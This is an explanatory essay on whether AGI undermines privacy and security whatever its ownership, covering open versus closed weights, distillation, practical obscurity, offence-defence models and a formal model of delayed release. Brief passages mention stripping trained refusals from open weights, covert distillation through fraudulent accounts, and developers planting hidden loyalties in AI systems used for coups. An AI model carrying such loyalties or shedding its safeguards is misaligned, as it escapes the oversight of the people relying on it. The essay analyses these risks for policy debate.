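# Does AGI disrupt privacy and security regardless of who controls it?

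## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a human expert. Most arguments about who should control it depend only on a looser definition, AI capable enough to transform a society. Companies could keep such systems and sell access to them, governments could reserve them for agencies and approved firms, or developers could publish them for anyone to copy. The choice matters for privacy and security because the same abilities can be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. A model that can sort a company's own correspondence can also sort a stranger's, and a model that finds flaws in a program can help the program's maker fix them or a thief exploit them.

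Some writers hold that who controls AGI matters less than it seems. They argue that many current protections for people depend on certain work being slow and expensive, and will fail once machines do that work cheaply, whoever owns the machines. How far they are right depends on what it means to control a model, how easily others can get around that control, and what the protections rely on.

### What the holder of a model can do

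A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it runs. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download. Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers often withhold the training data or the full code, so users can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

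The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to a model. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the next levels they can use it in a chat application, then send it requests from their own software, then fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) through the developer's service, and finally download the model itself.

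Gated access is closed access limited to a few selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a handful of partners access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar consortium called Daybreak. The developer does not always choose who gets access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July 2026 that the US government had begun to dictate who got the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

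| | Run it unobserved | Alter it | Monitor other people's use | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a closed model, gated or not | No | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | No | No |
| Developer of an open-weight model, after release | Yes | Its own copy only | Only on a service it runs itself | No |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes | Yes | Only on a service they run themselves | No |

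The sharpest difference, shown in the last column, is whether the developer can shut a model off after release. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted the use of two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce that rule on a shared cloud service, so, as The Next Web reported, it switched both models off worldwide. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on.

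Safeguards differ in the same way. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the computing cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade military use.

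The choice between open-weight and closed models affects privacy. A person who runs an open-weight model at home sends nothing to a provider, while every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines. The monitoring that lets the developer catch a criminal also lets it read everyone else's requests.

### How a withheld capability spreads

A developer that keeps its weights closed controls one copy of a capability. Others may still acquire the capability through theft, a leak, distillation, independent development or a rival's release.

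Theft means that an outsider breaks in and takes the model's weights file itself, while a leak means that someone with legitimate access passes it on. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

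Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking the file. The imitator sends the model large numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that distillation cannot produce a model equal to the original but can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American ones. The technique also has ordinary uses, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, defends it as a standard way to improve and test models.

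A developer with enough chips and expertise can reach the capability independently. Amodei's worst case is a model that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. No policy on open weights would affect such a model.

Lastly, a rival may publish a model with capabilities that other developers withhold. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months before. That comparison comes from a competitor and concerns a single skill. Still, a developer can use better security to stop theft and look for accounts that harvest its outputs, but it cannot control what a competitor trains and publishes.

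### Protections that rest on scarce labour

Much everyday privacy exists because finding things out takes work, even where no law forbids it. This is usually called practical obscurity. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it costs US federal agents to learn where someone drives. Following a car covertly takes about five cars and five agents and costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 for four weeks, a sum that few people were ever worth. A GPS tracker does the same job for $240, about 36 cents an hour. *United States v. Jones*, the 2012 Supreme Court case about GPS tracking, prompted the estimate. In that case, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

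Those figures cover gathering the data, but not the hours someone then spends making sense of it. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, separates surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and payment cards have already made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen to the recordings. Language models can do this work in that person's place, because they can summarise an hour's meeting on one page or sort millions of conversations by topic.

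Security has a similar dependence, and junk email shows it. Most people receive crude scam messages that went out to millions of others, and almost nobody receives one that a skilled criminal researched and wrote for them alone. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why with a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

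Suppose an attacker can make $2 from each user of a program with 10,000 users, but needs $50,000 of expert time to find a way in. The attack loses $30,000. If the program had ten million users, the attack would bring in $20 million, enough to pay for a great deal of expert time. So attackers and defenders both concentrate on popular software, and obscure programs get by with poor protection because attackers ignore them. If a model cuts the $50,000 to $1,000, the attack on the small program earns $19,000. Cheaper labour also lets the attacker tailor each attack and so make more from each victim. Previously, according to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker could target a few victims in depth or many victims broadly, but almost never both.

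When they wrote, models were still worse than human experts at discovering and exploiting flaws, so they argued only that AI would multiply common attacks. Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model have since built exploits, which removes much of the reason for limiting the argument to common attacks.

Neither mechanism depends on who owns the model, because the cost falls for anyone who can run it. But ownership affects who can run it, and laws restrain some of those people better than others. Bankston and Soltani proposed that when a new technique makes surveillance ten times cheaper, US courts should treat its use as an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Such a rule would use the law to restore a limit that high costs once imposed. It would restrain a police force that answers to courts, but would do very little about a foreign intelligence service or a criminal with a downloaded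 model.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AGI will upset privacy and security "regardless" may mean any of three things.

The strong version is that the outcome is the same whoever controls AGI. Similar harm under very different arrangements would support it, for example if break-ins were as common, the victims were the same kinds of people and surveillance was as widespread whether three companies or everyone held the best models. One large, lasting difference that investigators could trace to access would count heavily against it, such as a government reading its citizens' messages with a model they have no equivalent of. Both camps in the present dispute assume the strong version is false, since Amodei particularly fears control by authoritarian governments and the signatories of the open letter fear control by a few dominant providers.

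According to the moderate version, disruption comes anyway, but its timing, form and beneficiaries depend on who controls AGI. Scott Alexander makes a case of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which puts the lead of closed models over open ones at about six months. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, and the open ones are dangerous, Alexander expects the closed AIs themselves to have that time to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Supporting the moderate version would require evidence that withheld capabilities reappear elsewhere after a delay and that somebody uses that delay well. The moderate version would fail if the delay were too short to use or people wasted it, because control of the first model would then hardly affect timing. It would also fail if a few holders could keep a capability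 to themselves indefinitely, because control would then decide whether the disruption happens at all.

The weak version is the much narrower claim that one more open release adds little risk, because adequate substitutes are already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Trials would support the weak version if people with the new model did no better at harmful tasks than people with existing models and tools. They would undermine it if the new model made such a task newly feasible or much cheaper. Someone can accept the weak version for the tenth open model of a given strength and reject it for the first. It also implies nothing about the other two versions, since substitutes may be plentiful in a world that AI has already made much less safe.

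### Marginal risk

The weak version has to be measured by marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. This is a counterfactual comparison between the world with the release and the same world without it.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure. For tailored scam emails, an assessor would, roughly, specify the threat, estimate how many such emails criminals already send without open models, and estimate how many of them existing filters stop. The assessor would then gather evidence of how much the released model would add, judge how hard the addition would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework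 to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to characterise the marginal risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines, so the weak version remains untested for most releases.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Compared with Mythos Preview, Zhipu's model added little new exploit-building ability. But it may have added a lot for a criminal whom Anthropic would never have admitted to Project Glasswing, because the fair comparison there is with whatever else that criminal could use in September 2026.

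Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk accumulate. If each release is compared only with the one before it, an assessor might reasonably approve ten in a row that each raise a risk by 5 per cent, and the risk would end up about 63 per cent higher than it began.

### From open AGI to the dispute of 2026

The case for openness predates today's AI models. In *Open Source AI* (c. 2008), Hibbard predicted that superintelligent machines would bring "social chaos" under existing laws and economic systems. Hibbard wanted AI designs published to discourage corruption among those in charge, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. Hibbard stressed the danger of a small group using AI to rule everyone else. Hibbard admitted that malicious people could use an open design, but trusted the well-meaning to outcompete them. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in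 *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also leaned towards openness, but more hesitantly.

These writers had designs and code in mind, as did the critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open. Alexander, one of those critics, recalls that in 2016 they pictured AI as algorithms that could leak and let anyone who obtained them become a leading laboratory. That view changed because training is expensive. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use and adapt the model but cannot easily build a better one.

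By 2026 the argument, once held in workshops, had reached Washington. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from such scrutiny. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the US administration was considering action. On 24 July Nvidia and Microsoft led the open letter against restrictions, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI signed it and Anthropic did not, though Amodei wrote within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

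The US government has so far been lenient with open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that a planned voluntary review of advanced AI would exempt open models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Washington had by mid-October imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and had not put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

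## Arguments that the change comes under any owner, and the replies

The case that AGI will upset privacy and security whoever owns it draws on the history of technology, essays about police cameras and early proposals for controlling AGI. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI makes watching people and attacking computers cheap.
2. Many governments, companies and criminals gain from using it in these ways.
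3. Competition punishes anyone who abstains.
4. Nobody who controls such a system can withhold its abilities from others for long, or will choose to.
5. So the arrangements that now protect privacy and security fail.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AGI. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists a dozen ways AGI could disrupt society and suggests three tests for each. He expects serious trouble wherever AGI would allow the harm on a scale that was impossible before, somebody benefits from it, and no existing institutions would prevent it. Ownership matters in the third test, since courts can restrain some owners and not others.

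### Cheap tools and the people who want them

One item on Aguirre's list is that AGI could make expensive activities trivially easy and so upset social systems that depend on their cost. Practical obscurity is such a system, and this is the best-supported part of the argument. But a model makes only some of the work easier. It can read a million messages, but someone has to obtain them first. A government with access to a country's phone networks would gain far more from the same model than a jealous former partner, because it already has the data.

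Motive is harder to judge, at least for the worst attacks. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out in 2012 that much dangerous technical knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it. They thought this was because few people who join such groups can turn published research into working equipment, but they admitted that nobody could say how much safety this provided. AGI would reduce that safety, since a system that does intellectual work as well as an expert would supply the skill these groups lack. The rarity of such attacks in the past is therefore poor evidence of how rare they would be once AGI exists.

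The motive for using AGI for surveillance is fairly obvious. Aguirre expects governments to obtain the systems for military and surveillance use regardless of what companies prefer, and adds that many of the harms would come from permitted uses that earn the provider money. A developer can train a model to refuse to write a computer virus, but is much less likely to train it to refuse an employer who wants a weekly summary of what staff have been saying to each other.

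### Competition and its limits

The premise about competition comes from an old dispute over technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, some scholars wrote about technology as though it had a will. Later sociologists replied that anyone who studies an invention closely finds only people making decisions, and critics came to use "determinist" to dismiss claims.

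Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, tried to defend the older view by proposing a mechanism for it. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described it roughly as follows. A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the group must adopt it too or gradually lose money, territory and people to that rival. After enough rounds of this, nearly every surviving society uses the technology, although nobody decided that the whole world should. Wars can be rare, because leaders anticipate defeat and act before it comes.

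Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. The policy held for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He showed what their cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted the shelling to stop. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

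The story supports the premise, but it also shows that competition can take a long time to prevail. Japan could abstain for two centuries because it was an island that was hard to invade, and Dafoe concedes that few cases are so clear. He also cites a milder example from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its ideas about local democracy, until the costs became excessive around the Second World War. In both countries, generations lived under the old arrangement before competition ended it. A similar delay in the spread of AI surveillance would matter to everyone now alive.

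Broader evidence suggests that the pressure varies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt foreign technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when the international system is more competitive. If so, the premise is stronger when international competition is more intense. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times, though claims about falling behind an adversary still have great influence in domestic politics.

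Dafoe thinks both sides of the old dispute can be right at different scales, just as wind explains ripples on the sea and the moon explains its tides. Competition may explain why every great power acquires a technology over fifty years, but not how one city's police use it in a given year. Most questions about privacy arise at the smaller scale. For example, whether officers need a warrant to search camera footage has little effect on a country's military strength, so competition puts little pressure on that decision.

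Competition also pushes states to defend themselves. A country that leaves its hospitals and power grid open to cheap attacks loses ground to rivals, just as one that neglects its cyber forces does. Competition should therefore lead states to use AI both to break into computers and to protect them, which does not imply that all protection will fail.

Some scholars object to describing technological change as inevitable. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a political phenomenon with an antidemocratic slant, and asks what leads citizens to hold it. The worry is reasonable, since a legislature that thinks it has no choice will not look for alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what can be changed, or they will waste their effort where the system fully offsets it. That answers the charge that determinists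 are fatalistic, but it does not show that any particular claim of inevitability is true.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a capability spreads only as fast as organisations and laws allow, however quickly it is invented. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to rebuild them around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and government agencies to be similarly slow to adopt AI. This is a good reason to doubt that lawful surveillance will change overnight, but it is less reassuring about crime. A gang of five has no procurement rules or legacy systems, so slow institutions may hold back the defenders more than the attackers.

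### Whether anyone can withhold it

Goertzel and Pitt argued early on that governments could not stop AGI. They described an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a breakthrough that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI was achievable. After that, they argued, some countries would continue the research for its benefits even if others banned it, and negotiations would move much more slowly than the technology. A ban that many countries secretly broke could be worse than none, because it would give the lead to the states that cared least about safety.

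A ban before that moment would also fail because nobody could say what it covered. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a regulator telling a hedge fund to use simple statistics, and a programmer slipping in better machine learning code. They also noted that a dozen AGI experts at a workshop had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI but reached no definitive conclusions. They thought it absurd that a US government would force search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997 because better ones were a step towards AGI.

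They also did not trust a small, well-chosen group to keep AGI safe in secret. Somebody might subvert its leaders, an outside power might use force against it, or a member might defect for money or after a quarrel. These risks are a sound objection to relying on permanent secrecy, but a much weaker one if the secrecy only has to last a year.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since governments have restricted them with some success. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine did. Goertzel and Pitt replied that this control is imperfect and depends on development and testing leaving large physical traces that other countries can detect from far away. They thought nuclear power was even easier to regulate, because it belongs to one industry, the term is clearly understood and the economic benefit is modest. AI is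 harder to restrict. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens it less to a specific weapon than to an enabling technology such as electricity or the combustion engine, which changes almost everything an army or an economy does.

The comparison looks different for training a model and for running one:

| | Nuclear weapons | Training a leading model | Running a copy of its weights |
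|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Many thousands of advanced chips | A server, owned or rented |
| What outsiders can see | Tests and many of the plants | Very large data centres | Almost nothing |
| Cost of one more | A new supply of material | Another large training run | Close to nothing to copy the files |
| Civilian value | Little | Very large | Very large |

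Goertzel and Pitt thought it would be next to impossible to monitor AGI development. Training has since become an industrial process with visible buildings and few chip suppliers, so it now resembles nuclear development more than they expected. Running a copy of a trained model does not resemble it at all, which is why the decision to publish weights matters so much.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes how control could break down if very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone has built a safe one. This is more likely if better software matters more than computing power, if individuals can soon afford much more computing, and if organisations keep secrets badly. Bergal also warned that building a safe system first may not help, because it might be unable to defend people against unsafe ones built soon afterwards. Dafoe adds that secrecy about methods tends not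 to last, because once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to run the experiments, somebody is likely to rediscover the idea.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that other people could still gain access to AI models if the law reserved full access for a few companies. They could steal the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking. Anyone with about $100 million could train their own model, at 2023 prices. Ambitious people could also take jobs in the companies that have the models or in the departments that license them. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, concludes that trying to control the spread of models is pointless.

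Many developers would not want to withhold the abilities anyway, because they make money by selling them. A company can guard its weights carefully and still rent the model to millions of customers, so keeping the weights secret does very little to delay surveillance that the company's rules allow, such as sorting other people's correspondence.

Keeping an ability exclusive permanently would take more drastic steps. Aguirre reasons that an AGI race can end in only four ways: somebody stops it, one side wins and then stops the others, the sides destroy each other's capacity to race, or they all go on to build even more powerful systems. If the winner only got there first, others would soon build AGI too. A rival that saw a country about to gain a permanent lead would have strong reasons to steal or destroy the system before it was ready.

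The premise that nobody can hold back is also partly a product of policy. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that when developers publish their code and methods, more of them end up close to the front of the race. Suppose making a finished system controllable takes six more months of work. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. The same applies to a safeguard that makes a system a hundred times slower. The premise is therefore truer when developers publish their work than when they keep it secret, and an advocate of openness who relies on it is partly describing the effect of their own policy.

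Aguirre accepts the premise and still cares intensely about control. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Aguirre writes that under current conditions AGI would "almost inevitably" become widely available through release, leak or theft, and concludes that nobody should build it until they can contain it.

### From cheap attacks to failed protections

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if plentiful effort helps attackers more than defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, growth in investment favours offence while investment is low and defence once it is high enough.

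A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each search for them independently. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed:

usable flaws = 100 × attacker's chance of finding a flaw × (1 − defender's chance of finding it)

If the attacker and the defender each find 10 per cent of 100 flaws, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender has missed. If both improve to 50 per cent, the number rises to 25. At 90 per cent it falls back to 9, and at 99 per cent it is about 1. A model that makes flaws easier for everybody to find could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer later.

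The same calculation shows why it matters who has the model. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender only 10 per cent, the attacker can use 81 per cent of them. With the percentages reversed, the attacker can use 1 per cent. This simplified calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly the many small programs that nobody maintains, where a defender might find every flaw and still repair none.

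Software flaws can be patched, but privacy losses have no close equivalent. Once someone has used a model to work out from scattered traces where another person lives or who they are dating, nobody can take that knowledge back. People can encrypt their messages and companies can delete old records, but much of the material is already public or held by others. The argument that protection fails when attacks take less effort is therefore stronger for practical obscurity, where information is protected by being hard to find and piece together, than for software.

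Bostrom is most worried about technologies that permanently favour destruction. In the 2017 paper, he imagines that engineering a microorganism to wreck the natural environment becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it, by accident, for blackmail or in war. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, the risk that year would be about 3 per cent with three holders, and a release would be almost certain with a thousand. The claim that ownership makes no difference is weakest for harms of this kind, because the risk depends mostly on how many people have access.

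Bostrom generalised the thought in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Humanity may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. An example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials. Bostrom's main remedies are stronger global governance and preventive policing, which in the extreme case means constantly monitoring everyone.

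Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He assumed that nobody can halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage, and that humans are losing the ability to watch for it. He proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems across the world and in command of a very large number of robots. It would prevent dangerous inventions, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over power within 200 years.

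Goertzel answered the objection that the surveillance would be too hard to build by recommending David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that people will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Goertzel answered fears of a dictator by saying that the idea that power corrupts describes human psychology and need not apply to a machine with fixed goals. But people would have to choose those goals and switch the machine on, and Goertzel allowed that this might mean one party acting without anyone else's permission. Five months later, Goertzel and Pitt expressed strong scepticism about self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone.

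The AI Nanny and Bostrom's preventive policing both protect security by giving up most privacy. If either writer is right about the danger, people lose privacy under central control as well as under wide release. The losses would be very different, though, because under central control a single authority sees everything and forbids private spying, while under wide release any neighbour or criminal may be watching.

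### How "a change" becomes "the same change"

The argument's premises support the claim that protections based on expensive labour will weaken under any owner. People tend to conclude from this that ownership makes no difference, but that would follow only if all the ways of losing those protections were equally bad. Nuclear weapons show how much the outcomes can differ. Physicists in several countries were on the way to the bomb, and it would probably have arrived whoever built it first, but a world with nine nuclear powers is still very different from one with twenty-five.

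Part of Brin's argument sounds like the strong claim, and he is sometimes taken to believe it. "The cameras are coming; nothing will stop them," he told the Silicon Valley publication Metroactive in 1997. According to the P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society*, a summary of his book, Brin reasons that legal limits on surveillance will not stop governments, the rich, criminals or a technical elite from watching everyone else, but will take away the public's means of watching back.

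The other half of the case is about how much choice remains. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin describes two near-future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any public camera, and can also watch bookings at police headquarters and the staff in the camera control room. The equipment is nearly the same in both cities, and street crime has fallen in both. Brin regards them as completely different places to live, because only the second lets citizens hold the people who watch them to account.

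Schneier, in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), replied that mutual disclosure is fair only between people of similar power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can look it up in databases and put it on a list, but the driver gains nothing comparable from learning the officer's name. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), he therefore favoured laws that open government records to the public and opposed warrantless surveillance of everyone. Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, answered that markets, science and democracy do better the more their participants know.

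Schneier has the stronger argument on one point, because footage of police misconduct changes little unless courts or voters can act on it. AI adds a further difficulty for Brin. Nobody has time to watch the public feed from ten thousand cameras, so citizens in Brin's better city could hold the police to account only if they too had capable AI models to search it.

Howard makes a related argument about the models themselves. Those with the full weights can use them to build better models faster, while the public gets only "a small window into the full model". If AI becomes powerful enough, Howard fears, the few organisations with full access could become stronger than any state. Howard also claims that nobody can stop models from spreading. Both claims can hold, though they seem to conflict, if models spread only to some people. Restriction would then leave the best systems with those who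 can afford to train them and those willing to steal them, while law-abiding people without much money would have only the limited service offered to the public.

In an AI Frontiers essay, Aguirre expects wide release to shift power toward terrorist groups and poor, hostile states. A free expert in every field would help them a great deal, but it would add little for the United States and its allies, which already employ leading virologists, nuclear engineers and security experts. This is compatible with Howard's argument, which is about who loses when access is narrow.

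*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the risks of narrow access to AI. Nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out orders, and some coups have collapsed because those people refused. AI that can do their work removes that check. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems built to obey one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer plants in systems other people rely on, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

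This protection also rests on scarce labour, like the cost of following a car, but here it matters a great deal who owns the AI. A stalker benefits from cheap surveillance whether or not other people have it, while someone plotting a coup benefits most when nobody else has comparable AI, because an army or a parliament with equally good AI could detect the plot and resist it. For cheap labour to lead to a coup, someone must also control much more of it than everyone else does.

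Wide release would reduce that danger by less than its supporters hope. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. But when everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power and data, largely those who are already rich or powerful. This may reverse if computing power is plentiful and progress depends on a single missing insight, since a small team could then supply it. If anyone could download the weights of a strong model, a household might run one copy to manage its accounts, while an intelligence agency ran a hundred thousand on intercepted messages that only it had.

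## Formal models of withholding and release

A developer that keeps its model's weights private usually hopes to slow down criminals and hostile states long enough for everyone else to prepare. Whether this works depends on whom the policy delays. A foreign intelligence service can try to steal the weights or distil the hosted model, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. Withholding the model might therefore delay the volunteer longer than the intelligence service. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

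### Three groups and four policies

Commey imagines a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory refuses them access. Opportunistic adversaries mostly cannot, and their number grows as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that would use the model to protect systems.

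The laboratory can offer controlled access through a hosted or gated service. It can choose a defender-first window, giving selected defenders the model at once and publishing the weights later. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards such as trained refusals or with very few restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists, and that they slightly hinder legitimate work.

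Each policy receives a welfare score:

welfare = discounted sum over time of (benefits − harm) − one-time loss

Harm rises with the adversaries' capability relative to the defenders', and opportunistic misuse adds to it. The one-time loss mainly reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights. In arbitrary units, the baseline looks like this:

| Policy | Reach among defenders | Opportunistic misuse per year | Benefits per year | One-time loss | Welfare |
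|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Defender-first window | 0.48, then 1.00 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.38 on release | −1.07 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

A window of 1.72 years is best by a narrow margin. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Commey also chose all the inputs for illustration, so the ranking is much less informative than what changes it.

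### Whom withholding delays

Commey treats the wait for a substitute as exponential, so a group still without one has the same chance of finding it in the next week however long it has already waited. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average of 1.43 years. Rates for separate routes add up. If an agency could expect to succeed by theft at a rate of 0.30, by distillation at 0.40 and through a rival's release at 0.25, its overall rate would be 0.95.

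Commey then adds up the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, access three years from now counts about a third as much as access today. Someone who has the model from the first day onwards gets 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. A group that has to find a substitute gets only part of that:

discounted access = (1 ÷ discount rate) × substitution rate ÷ (substitution rate + discount rate)

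If we treat the discount rate as the chance each year that the capability stops mattering, perhaps because something better replaces it, then the fraction is the probability that the substitute arrives before that happens. For the adversaries it is 0.95 ÷ 1.30, or 0.73, which gives them about 2.09 discounted years. For the defenders it is 0.70 ÷ 1.05, or 0.67, which gives them about 1.90.

A group that searches faster always has a better chance of finding the substitute in time. So, whatever the discount rate, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline their advantage is fairly small, about 10 per cent. Withholding still reduces the adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years, from the 2.86 they would have had under immediate release, while defenders lose 0.95.

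If substitutes came much faster, control would matter much less to adversaries and defenders. With average waits of one month for adversaries and two for defenders, adversaries would get 97 per cent of the access that immediate release would have given them, and defenders 94 per cent. The strong claim, that the outcome is the same whoever has control, would then be nearly true for both groups. It would still be false for opportunists, who have almost no way of finding a substitute.

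A policymaker may care more about a particular date than about the whole future. Release adds to a group's capability on that date only if the group would otherwise still be without a substitute:

expected gain from release = usefulness of the capability × e^(−substitution rate × years)

After one year, sophisticated adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders at these rates, but it adds more to the adversaries if defenders search faster. With search rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries. Release can also add more to the adversaries when the capability is much better suited to attack. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries search four times as fast as defenders but find the capability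 five times as useful, and release adds slightly more to the adversaries. Opportunists gain nearly the whole capability in every case.

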